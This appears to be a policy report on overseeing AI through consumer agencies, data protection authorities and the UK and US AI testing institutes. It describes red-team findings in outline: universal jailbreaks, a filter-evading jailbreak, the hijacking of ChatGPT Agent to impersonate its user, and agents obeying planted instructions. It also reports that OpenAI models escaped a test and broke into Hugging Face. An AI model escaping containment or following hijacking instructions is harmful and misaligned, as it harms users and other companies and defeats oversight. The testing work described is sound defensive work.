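In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against moving decisions to a central authority. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs exists only in pieces scattered among people who know their own circumstances. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty steamers. No central planner could collect such knowledge in time to use it, because it changes daily and people often can't put it into words.

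Users of AI agents know many things that an agency doesn't. For example, a developer knows that one folder holds worthless test data and the next holds the only copy of a client's accounts. An agency's rule about deleting files would have to treat both folders alike. Similarly, the regulator in Shavell's model makes mistakes because it doesn't know how risky each company is.

The objection from autonomy applies even when users choose badly. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for her own good. A rule that protected her from a rude chatbot or a risky setting on her own computer would be paternalism in this sense.

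Mill also discussed a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, the decision is normally his. For AI, this supports warning users about a risk before taking the choice away from them, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to do more. But the research on privacy notices found that warnings often fail to inform people. A user who accepts terms she has not understood is more like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe than one who knows and decides to cross anyway.

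People also want different things. A hospital may want its AI agent to stop at every doubtful step, while a hobbyist would rather lose an occasional file than answer frequent prompts. An adult might use a companion chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with her brother, and restrictions designed for a fourteen-year-old would get in her way. Separate rules for adults and children avoid this problem but require companies to check ages, which reduces everyone's privacy. Any uniform rule leaves some people worse off, and an agency may not hear from them, because people seldom complain about the absence of a feature that companies were never allowed to build.

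Competition adds a practical argument for leaving oversight to users, because customers who dislike a product can leave, and companies can respond faster than any regulator. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, while an agency might have needed longer to determine whether it had jurisdiction. The threat of losing users also pushes companies to fix problems that no lawmaker has thought of.

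But customers can only punish faults they recognise. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* gives the hypothetical example of an insect repellent that is too weak to work, sold to buyers who believe it does. Rival sellers cut their prices until none of them profits from the deception, but buyers still waste their money. Competition can even make matters worse for frontier models, because a developer may pay for months of safety testing that its customers cannot see and its rivals may skip.

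The arguments for leaving oversight to users hold completely for tone settings, where the user knows what she wants, bears the result and can change her mind in seconds. They mostly hold for an AI agent working on the user's own files, provided she has a backup and a reliable record of what the agent did. An agency might reasonably require companies to provide both, but it has no good reason to decide which files she may risk.

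User oversight works for one part of the training data problem. Some people are glad to contribute their chats and others hate the idea, so that choice should remain theirs. But users don't know what happens inside the company afterwards, and competition gives it little reason to honour a refusal that nobody can check.

Mill meant his principle to apply only to adults, not minors. Local knowledge still has some value here, because parents know whether their daughter is using a chatbot to practise French or to avoid school. That supports giving parents their own controls, in addition to a legal minimum that protects children whose parents never use them.

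The arguments for leaving oversight to users fail for dangerous capabilities, because a user who accepted the risk would be accepting it on behalf of everyone else. Hayek's point about knowledge still applies in a different way, since an agency will make poor rules unless developers' staff tell it what they know. The arguments also fail for biased hiring. An employer may understand the job better than any official, but its freedom to choose its tools does not entitle it to treat applicants unfairly. If it never learns which good candidates the software rejected, it also has no reason to switch to a fairer product.

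## Consumer and data protection agencies: their powers and record

Consumer and data protection agencies can oversee AI companies under existing law. Their statutes cover unfair selling and the misuse of personal data in any industry, and they can demand records that users never see. The FTC and Europe's data protection authorities have worked on AI cases for several years, so they can be judged on their record.

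### How a case proceeds

An FTC case can start with a complaint, a news report or the agency's own research. The agency then usually sends the company a civil investigative demand, a subpoena-like order to hand over documents or answer questions. OpenAI and Anthropic each received one in October 2026. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the demands were each over 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies.

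If the evidence is strong enough, the FTC's commissioners vote to bring a complaint. Most companies settle by accepting an order, which typically lasts 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. But a company that breaks an order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for breaking it. Much of the FTC's power therefore depends on whether it monitors companies after they settle.

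Data protection authorities have stronger powers from the start. Under the GDPR, they can demand information from a company, enter its premises and order it to stop using personal data. They can also fine a first offender up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The unfairness test and a companion chatbot

The FTC can act against deception, such as a false advertising claim, and against unfairness, which does not require a false statement. In the 1970s it used its unfairness power freely to pursue its own view of public policy. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that when the agency proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children in 1978, the Washington Post warned of a "great national nanny" and Congress curbed the agency's powers. The FTC adopted a narrower test in 1980, and Congress wrote it into law in 1994.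 According to the FTC's own account, the agency then almost entirely avoided using the power for the rest of the decade.

Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Unfairness*, a practice is unfair only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It causes substantial injury. (The 1994 law also covers practices that are likely to.)
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

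A companion chatbot might keep up a romantic role-play with a fourteen-year-old and continue the story when she mentions suicide. If she then harms herself, that is clearly a substantial injury. If she only becomes tired and withdrawn, the case is harder, because under the 1980 statement emotional harm alone does not ordinarily count. The agency would also have to show that the chatbot made the harm more likely, which is difficult because unhappy teenagers may be more drawn to companion chatbots. It would need chat records from many children, including some who came to no harm.

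The girl probably could not have avoided the injury, since neither she nor her parents could easily notice it in time. The FTC has used a similar argument about money. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million after the agency alleged that it had let children run up charges in apps without their parents' consent. An adult who can close the app has a weaker claim, unless the chatbot has misled her about what it is. Some characters on Character.AI, a popular companion service, presented themselves as psychologists or doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

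Whether the benefits outweigh the injury depends on how the FTC defines the practice it challenges. If it challenged companion chatbots as a whole, it would have to consider that they comfort lonely people and let shy people rehearse conversations. It would do better to challenge a chatbot's failure to stop a role-play when a child mentions suicide, since hardly anyone benefits from that failure. The company could still argue that a fix would require age checks or interrupt harmless fiction.

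The test therefore gives the FTC a good case against particular practices involving children and a much weaker one against products that adults enjoy too much. Mill would have drawn much the same line. But the FTC would find it difficult to act against flattery that users rate highly, because the harm is often subtle and many of the people affected would deny being harmed.

### What a rule achieved that a notice did not

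The best evidence that a rule can protect people better than a notice comes from credit cards. The US CARD Act of 2009 limited the fees banks could charge and required monthly statements to show how much a customer would have to pay each month to clear her debt in 36 months. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured the effects of both provisions in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using data from 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks.

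Card fees might have fallen after 2009 anyway as the economy recovered, so the researchers compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the same banks issued on similar terms but which the Act did not cover. Fees on the two had moved together before the law, so a larger fall in consumer-card fees afterwards would probably be due to the Act.

The fee limits worked. Fees as a share of the amount borrowed fell by 5.3 percentage points for people with low credit scores and by 1.6 points across all cardholders. On total US card debt of $744 billion, the overall drop comes to $11.9 billion a year. Banks did not noticeably raise interest rates or lend less to make up for it.

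The notice raised the share of accounts paying at roughly the 36-month rate by only 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it saved at most $57 million a year in interest, less than 1% of what the fee limits saved.

The data could not rule out that higher interest charges had cancelled up to 61% of the savings on fees. Even then, the limits would have saved about $4.6 billion, some 80 times as much as the notice. The notice may have had less effect because many people who banked online never opened the full statement that contained it, but people overlook AI companies' notices too.

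More than half of the fall in fees for people with low credit scores came from a rule that let banks charge for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had opted in to the fee. Banks mostly kept allowing purchases over the limit but stopped charging for them. This user control worked very well once the law had set a protective default and banks had to persuade people to change it. The training settings in ChatGPT and Claude have the opposite default, so users have to act to refuse.

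The study is less encouraging about what agencies could do for AI. Congress had set most of the terms, and anyone can check whether a late fee is above $25, but there is no equally simple way to measure whether a chatbot is manipulating a teenager. Fee limits are a better model for rules about defaults, age limits or how long a company keeps data than for rules about the content of a conversation.

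### The FTC's AI cases

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to test the software's accuracy and that it produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one case, employees stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl. Rite Aid had not told customers about the system, so they had no way to avoid it.

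In December 2023 the FTC used its unfairness power to bar Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the photos and the algorithms it had built from them. This is the agency's clearest success with AI, because it protected people who had never chosen to use the system. But the ban came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the technology, and the company paid no fine. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, before even half of the ban had passed.

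Most of the cases that followed were about deception. In September 2024 the FTC announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, agency staff described three of them as an old type of scam, the deceptive business opportunity. Another of the five, DoNotPay, paid $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had claimed its AI-text detector was 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text.

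In these cases the FTC only had to compare an advertisement with the product, as it has done for a century. This benefits customers, who could not easily have tested the claims themselves. But catching exaggerated claims takes much less technical skill than finding a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In December 2024, Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering the feature. The FTC cancelled the order a year later. This was its first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Under the plan, the FTC had to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

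The legal argument for cancelling the order was respectable. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* notes that the original complaint did not identify any fake review that had been published, and argues that a tool with honest uses is not unlawful merely because someone might misuse it. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, had made much the same case when he voted against the order in 2024, so he did not invent it to please the White House. But people who read fake reviews rarely know it and so can't complain, and the agency could have looked for published examples before bringing the case or before dropping it. The reversal also gives companies under 20-year orders reason to hope that a friendlier administration will cancel them.

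The FTC can also investigate an industry without suspecting any particular company. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain what they had done to evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots, limit harm to children and warn parents. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* reports that they had 45 days to answer. Nobody outside the companies could have gathered this information from public sources, and the FTC can compare the answers to see which safeguards are already practical.

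Events moved faster than the inquiry, and by October 2026 the developer of Character.AI was in bankruptcy proceedings. Forty state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their own states, had asked the court to protect Character.AI's users. A buyer might acquire users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships, and the attorneys general warned that a new owner could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on some features for minors. States had begun investigating after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. A binding order soon after that would have done more for users than a claim against a bankrupt company.

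### What 2026 added

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on deception. It reasoned that AI companies market their chatbots as helpful, so users expect the most accurate answers possible. A developer that "steers" answers towards another goal without clearly disclosing it would therefore probably be deceiving users. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the policy could cover a company that changes a model's answers to comply with AI laws in states such as Colorado.

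The idea has some merit, because a chatbot that secretly favoured its developer's advertisers would mislead people, who could hardly detect it. But Techdirt objects that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer, much like the fault the FTC had found in its own case against Rytr. Techdirt also argues that a developer's choices about what a model says are editing, which the US Constitution protects. The proposed remedy is another disclosure, which few users are likely to read.

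The agency then turned to the summer's security incidents. News of an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The document demands followed in mid-October. By the end of the month, the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

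Consumer law does not fit these incidents well. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another technology company, and the model responsible was not on sale. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC may instead compare what the companies told customers about safety with their records. If the two differ, the FTC could have a strong case. It would be harder to bring a case against a developer that had made no claims about safety, even if its models had done the same damage.

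### Europe's data protection authorities

European authorities can impose much larger penalties than the FTC can for a first offence, but few complaints lead to a penalty. France's authority, the CNIL, received 17,772 complaints in 2024 and issued 87 sanctions. Of these, 69 went through a simplified procedure in which fines cannot exceed €20,000. The privacy group noyb calculated from official statistics that about 1.3% of cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

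A low share of fines is not necessarily a failure, since some complaints are unfounded and a company may fix a problem as soon as the authority writes to it. Still, a company that expects a fine in roughly one case in a hundred has less reason to be careful, particularly if the decision is years away. In May 2018 a French campaign group complained about LinkedIn's use of personal data for advertising. The Irish authority, responsible because LinkedIn's European base is in Dublin, fined the company €310 million in October 2024. From 2027, an EU regulation adopted in 2025 will generally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex cases.

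Court challenges delay or cancel many of the largest fines. Luxembourg's Administrative Court struck down a €746 million fine against Amazon in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but it struck down the fine because the authority had not assessed whether the company was negligent, which EU case law requires it to do.

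Ireland is responsible for so many companies because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop". A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main European establishment. This spares it 27 separate investigations and should produce consistent decisions. It also leaves a few authorities with most of the work on large technology companies, many of which have chosen Ireland.

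### Italy's case against ChatGPT

The best-known European case about a chatbot ended because of this rule. On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach, and ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users and began negotiating. It restored the service at the end of April, after adding an age confirmation and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

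Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated that the ban cut the output of Italian software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by about half in its first two working days. Output then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. But in a month the Garante had won changes, including a new user control, that individual users could not have obtained by complaining to OpenAI.

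The attempt to punish OpenAI took much longer. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided in November to fine the company €15 million. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. It also faulted the company for not reporting the breach to the regulator and for having no system to check users' ages. OpenAI was to pay for a six-month information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites.

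The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its proceedings. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were over before that date, and it had passed only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court rejected this distinction because an authority would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew whether it had jurisdiction, and two authorities could end up with parts of the same case. The court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, responsibility can move between authorities until one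 of them has made a final decision.

The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, so almost three years after the ban there was still no ruling on whether the company had been entitled to train ChatGPT on Italians' data.

PPC Land argues that the one-stop shop gives companies a reason to set up where enforcement suits them. The dates in this case don't prove that OpenAI did so, since it created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, before the Italian ban and ten months before the formal proceedings. But the ruling allows a company to move an unfinished case to another country by opening an office there. The new authority may have to repeat some of the work and may have different priorities.

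*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) sums up the record as "one fine, zero survivors". This is slightly too harsh, because the Garante also fined the developer of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) connects that case with age verification. The authorities have also achieved faster results without fines. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. Two months earlier, Meta had delayed its own training in Europe at the authority's request.

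These early interventions helped users more than the fines did, because they changed what a company was doing while the change still mattered. But they required less proof, and an authority that can halt a service on suspicion will sometimes be wrong. Its mistakes also harm the users who lose the service. Short time limits and quick access to a court would reduce that risk without taking the power away.

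### Staff and money

These agencies oversee whole economies, so only a small part of their budgets can go to AI.

| Agency | Staff | Annual money |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | About 1,100 planned for 2026, down from about 1,300 in 2024 | $383.6 million requested for 2026, down from $425.7 million in 2025 |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | About 1,700 at the start of 2025 | Legal maximum cut in 2025 from $823 million to about $446 million |
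| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | About 250 at the end of 2024 | About €28 million in 2024 |
| France's CNIL | Just under 300 in 2024 | About €30 million in 2024 |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how quickly an agency can lose its capacity. It supervises lenders, and in 2022 it reminded them that they must tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, even when using a complex algorithm. In April 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its staff, which would have left about 200, but the courts blocked the plan. That July, Congress cut the maximum the Bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

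The administration then argued that the Bureau could not lawfully draw any money because the Federal Reserve was making no profit. A federal judge rejected this in December 2025, and the following month the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, requested $145 million. The Bureau's statutory powers over lenders stayed largely intact. An applicant rejected by an algorithm could still file a complaint, but had much less reason to expect anyone to investigate the lender.

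Ireland's Data Protection Commission has a growing budget but an enormous remit. Its 250 staff handle complaints from the Irish public and also lead European cases against Meta, Google, TikTok, X and OpenAI. Any one of those companies can spend more on a single lawsuit than the commission spends in a year.

### Measured against the five requirements

These agencies' greatest strength is their legal powers. They can compel a company to answer, and their orders have made companies delete algorithms, suspend training and change how a chatbot treats its users. Europe's authorities can also fine a first offender heavily, though the Amazon and OpenAI rulings show that a procedural mistake can undo years of work. The FTC has weaker powers over first offences, which matters more in a fast-moving industry because a company may have replaced the product by the time it breaks an order.

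A civil investigative demand lets an agency obtain internal records that no user or journalist could get, and a company can't refuse simply because the contents are embarrassing. But an agency normally sends one after it has heard of a problem. None of these agencies routinely examines a frontier model before release, and a demand for documents will not reveal a dangerous ability that the developer has missed.

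Few staff at these agencies specialise in AI. The CNIL set up an AI department in 2023 with five people, and the FTC created a technology office the same year to help its lawyers. The CNIL's small team has still helped produce detailed guidance on training models lawfully, which may prevent some violations. An agency mostly needs investigators and lawyers to pursue a false advertisement or a missing age check, but to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, it would have to hire people with quite different skills or borrow them from another institution.

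Agency independence differs sharply between the EU and the US. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act free of outside influence, including government instructions. At the FTC, only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans, when the agency cancelled the Rytr order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). President Trump had removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Ferguson now also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a White House body on AI.

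Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it expected to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demands for testimony appeared to confirm this. The incidents gave the FTC good reason to investigate, and it had sent OpenAI the same kind of document demand. But the FTC's chair also works on the president's AI policy, and the agency has no commissioner from the other party, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is acting on the evidence or on the White House's wishes. They would have the same doubt if it cleared a company the president liked.

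## The British and American AI safety institutes: staff, money and access

Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon requires specialists, whom consumer and data protection agencies mostly lack. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an institute to employ them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now has more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller and has been renamed twice. Both have tested frontier models before release, but only with the developer's permission, and neither can stop a release.

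### How an institute tests a model

Pre-deployment testing starts with an agreement on what the developer will share, and testers often need more access than customers will get. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain a lot of information about them, which someone could use if they stole the model or got around its refusals. When AISI examined OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it versions of the models that did not refuse, along with unpublished details of how the protections worked.

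The testers then look for dangerous abilities. In cyber security they can do this fairly directly, by giving a model hacking tasks and recording how often it succeeds. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth in early 2024.

Biology and chemistry are harder to test, because testers can't let a model help make a real weapon. They use substitutes, such as questions written by experts and harmless laboratory work. They also try to measure "uplift", which is how much further a novice gets with the model than without it. A model that answers difficult questions correctly might still not help a novice much in a laboratory, so these results are more open to dispute than a successful break-in.

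Testers also attack the model's safeguards. They look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer a wide range of harmful requests.

Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer and tells its own government about the risks. The institute can detect a problem and judge how serious it is, but the developer decides whether to fix it, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. The institute can check that a fix worked only if the developer lets it test again.

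Even a thorough test is better at showing that a model has an ability than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a computer clearly has that ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or another week of trying. The developer sets the launch date, so it largely controls how long the testers have.

American car safety works differently, as the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) points out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. The AI institutes can run tests but cannot set standards that developers must meet.

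### AISI's money and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million a year. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the department's research budget for the four years from April 2026 includes £240 million for AISI. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than AISI's own figure, though the two figures may not cover the same spending.

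AISI's funding is generous compared with that of the agencies that enforce privacy law. Its annual funding exceeds the combined 2024 budgets of the French and Irish data protection authorities, which oversee whole economies, while AISI concentrates on a small number of developers. But AISI competes for staff with those developers, which can pay far more. In its 2025 job advertisements, most offers were listed at between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a civil service salary and a technical allowance. The allowance can double a civil servant's pay, but the total can still be well below what a leading AI company offers.

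*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with drawing top technical people into government despite the lower salaries. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior staff came from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People who have worked inside these companies know where to look for faults. They may also have friends there or hope to go back, which is a common route to regulatory capture.

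DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That is slightly more than one a month from November 2023, when testing began, to March 2026, the end of the period the report covers. The total doesn't show how thorough the tests were, because a few days testing a finished product counts the same as several weeks testing an unprotected version.

### What the tests have changed

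In March 2026 a British minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number in the dozens. Narayan has an interest in praising an institute his government funds, but the developers have given similar accounts.

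OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI addressed some with software fixes and others by retraining the systems that detect misuse. Anthropic said government testers had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's filters missed them. In response, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards, which should also stop similar attacks.

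In July 2025 the American institute tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and carry out tasks. Its testers combined two security flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, which let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on sites where she had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. A user booking a flight through the agent could not have found this problem, and an approval prompt would probably not have revealed it.

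Safeguards have improved since testing began. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, an estimated 40-fold increase. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would discourage a casual troublemaker, but probably not a determined group with some skill. The improvement isn't all due to AISI, since developers had their own reasons to strengthen their products.

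All of these examples are repairs, and most probably cost far less than delaying a launch. A developer that fixes a security flaw in a day may behave very differently if testers conclude that the model is too dangerous to release. Voluntary testing works best when the institute and the company want the same thing, and both want to remove hidden security flaws.

AISI can also test models that anyone can download, without needing the developers' permission. In a comparison of hacking abilities, it found that two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A safeguard that AISI helps to strengthen on an American model may therefore provide about half a year of protection before someone can download a similarly capable model and remove its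 safeguards. That is long enough to repair much vulnerable software, but only if its owners hear about the danger promptly.

Other research looks for protections that might still work after a model is downloaded. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of protein-design models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and targeted the dangerous abilities fairly precisely, but further training might restore them. Such findings can help developers even if AISI has never tested their models before release.

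In August 2026 AISI paused testing after an incident during its own tests. The pause was sensible, especially since OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face that summer. A public institute that gives a model hacking tasks needs to contain it as carefully as a company does. But developers do not have to wait for AISI to resume, so they can release a model during a pause without the institute having examined it.

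### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By late October 2026 it had its present name, CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

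Britain had already dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that "security" better described the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A rejected job applicant who suspects that hiring software is biased therefore has to seek help elsewhere, such as from the regulators that enforce equality and data protection law.

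CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, even though most of the leading developers are American. In April 2026 the US government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. Uncertainty about who will lead the agency makes it difficult to recruit specialists or persuade companies to share their most sensitive secrets.

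CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. In one published in September 2025, it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A company choosing a model for its own agents could use that comparison. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also used the evaluation to promote American AI. Publishing a test does not keep politics out of it, but it lets outsiders examine the method and dispute the conclusion.

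In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had called for more money and support for the institute. The call may be sincere, since the institute had found flaws in OpenAI's product before criminals could use them. A developer may also prefer a single federal tester that cannot block releases over many state laws with penalties.

One recent piece of CAISSI's work did become public through a company. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI models, worked with the institute on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered around half the questions correctly; the best scored about 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. They were also no more likely to refuse questions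 that combined high risk with little benefit.

This arrangement lets a small institute do more than its budget would otherwise allow. It also creates a conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. CAISI could reduce the problem by having several companies build tests and by checking the results itself, though checking also requires staff and money.

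### The informal line to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. A formal order to change a report would leave a record that Congress could demand, but an informal conversation may not. Staff who remember two directors leaving within a year might also decide to omit such findings from their drafts.

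Others argue that being close to President Trump could give the American institute more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both. There is a precedent in Britain, where Jade Leung is both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A test result is more likely to influence policy if someone who understands it can explain it to the head of government.

AISI, however, still publishes much of its research, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if its public conclusions differ from its evidence. CAISI moved closer to the White House after its reports stopped, which makes political interference harder to detect. More money would improve CAISI's testing, but the public would have little way of knowing whether anyone outside government had received the results unaltered.

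### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate route for the government to examine frontier models. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that it works in stages:

1. A small group of national security officials develops classified benchmarks, or standardised tests, for advanced hacking abilities.
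2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models pass a secret threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to anyone else.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, ahead of a wider release.

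The sequence makes sense for hacking. If a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the operator needs time to fix them before criminals get the same model. But developers can decline to take part, or offer less than the 30-day maximum. The benchmarks also cover only hacking, so a model could pass them all and still give dangerous advice about biological viruses.

There are good reasons to keep the questions secret. Developers may deliberately or accidentally train a model on a published test, after which a high score proves little. A list of the attacks that most worry the government would also help attackers. But the government could still publish its general method and how often the tests give the wrong answer. Scale did some of this with DualChem, withholding the test data but describing the questions and the overall results.

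The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Favouritism is a danger because a company that gets a powerful hacking tool weeks before its competitors gains a commercial advantage as well as better security.

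The Federation proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. The government funds these centres and restricts their outside work, so they do not depend on the developers they would assess. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Using them would address the risk of industry influence but do less about political influence, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres and also includes the NSA. The Federation also wants the criteria for trusted partners to be published, which would be easier and probably do more to prevent favouritism.

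The government completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News found on 10 September that it had still not published it. A developer that has seen the framework can decide whether to cooperate, but customers and other countries have to trust that the tests are worthwhile.

### The access dispute of September 2026

AISI's lack of legal powers became a serious problem in September 2026. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

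A senior American official said the reason was "because they're American companies", and that this was already the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This concern is reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software is sensitive and every additional laboratory that holds it adds some risk of a leak. But Britain is a close ally, and its testers had been examining American models since 2023. A second team can also find flaws that the first missed, which helps protect Americans too.

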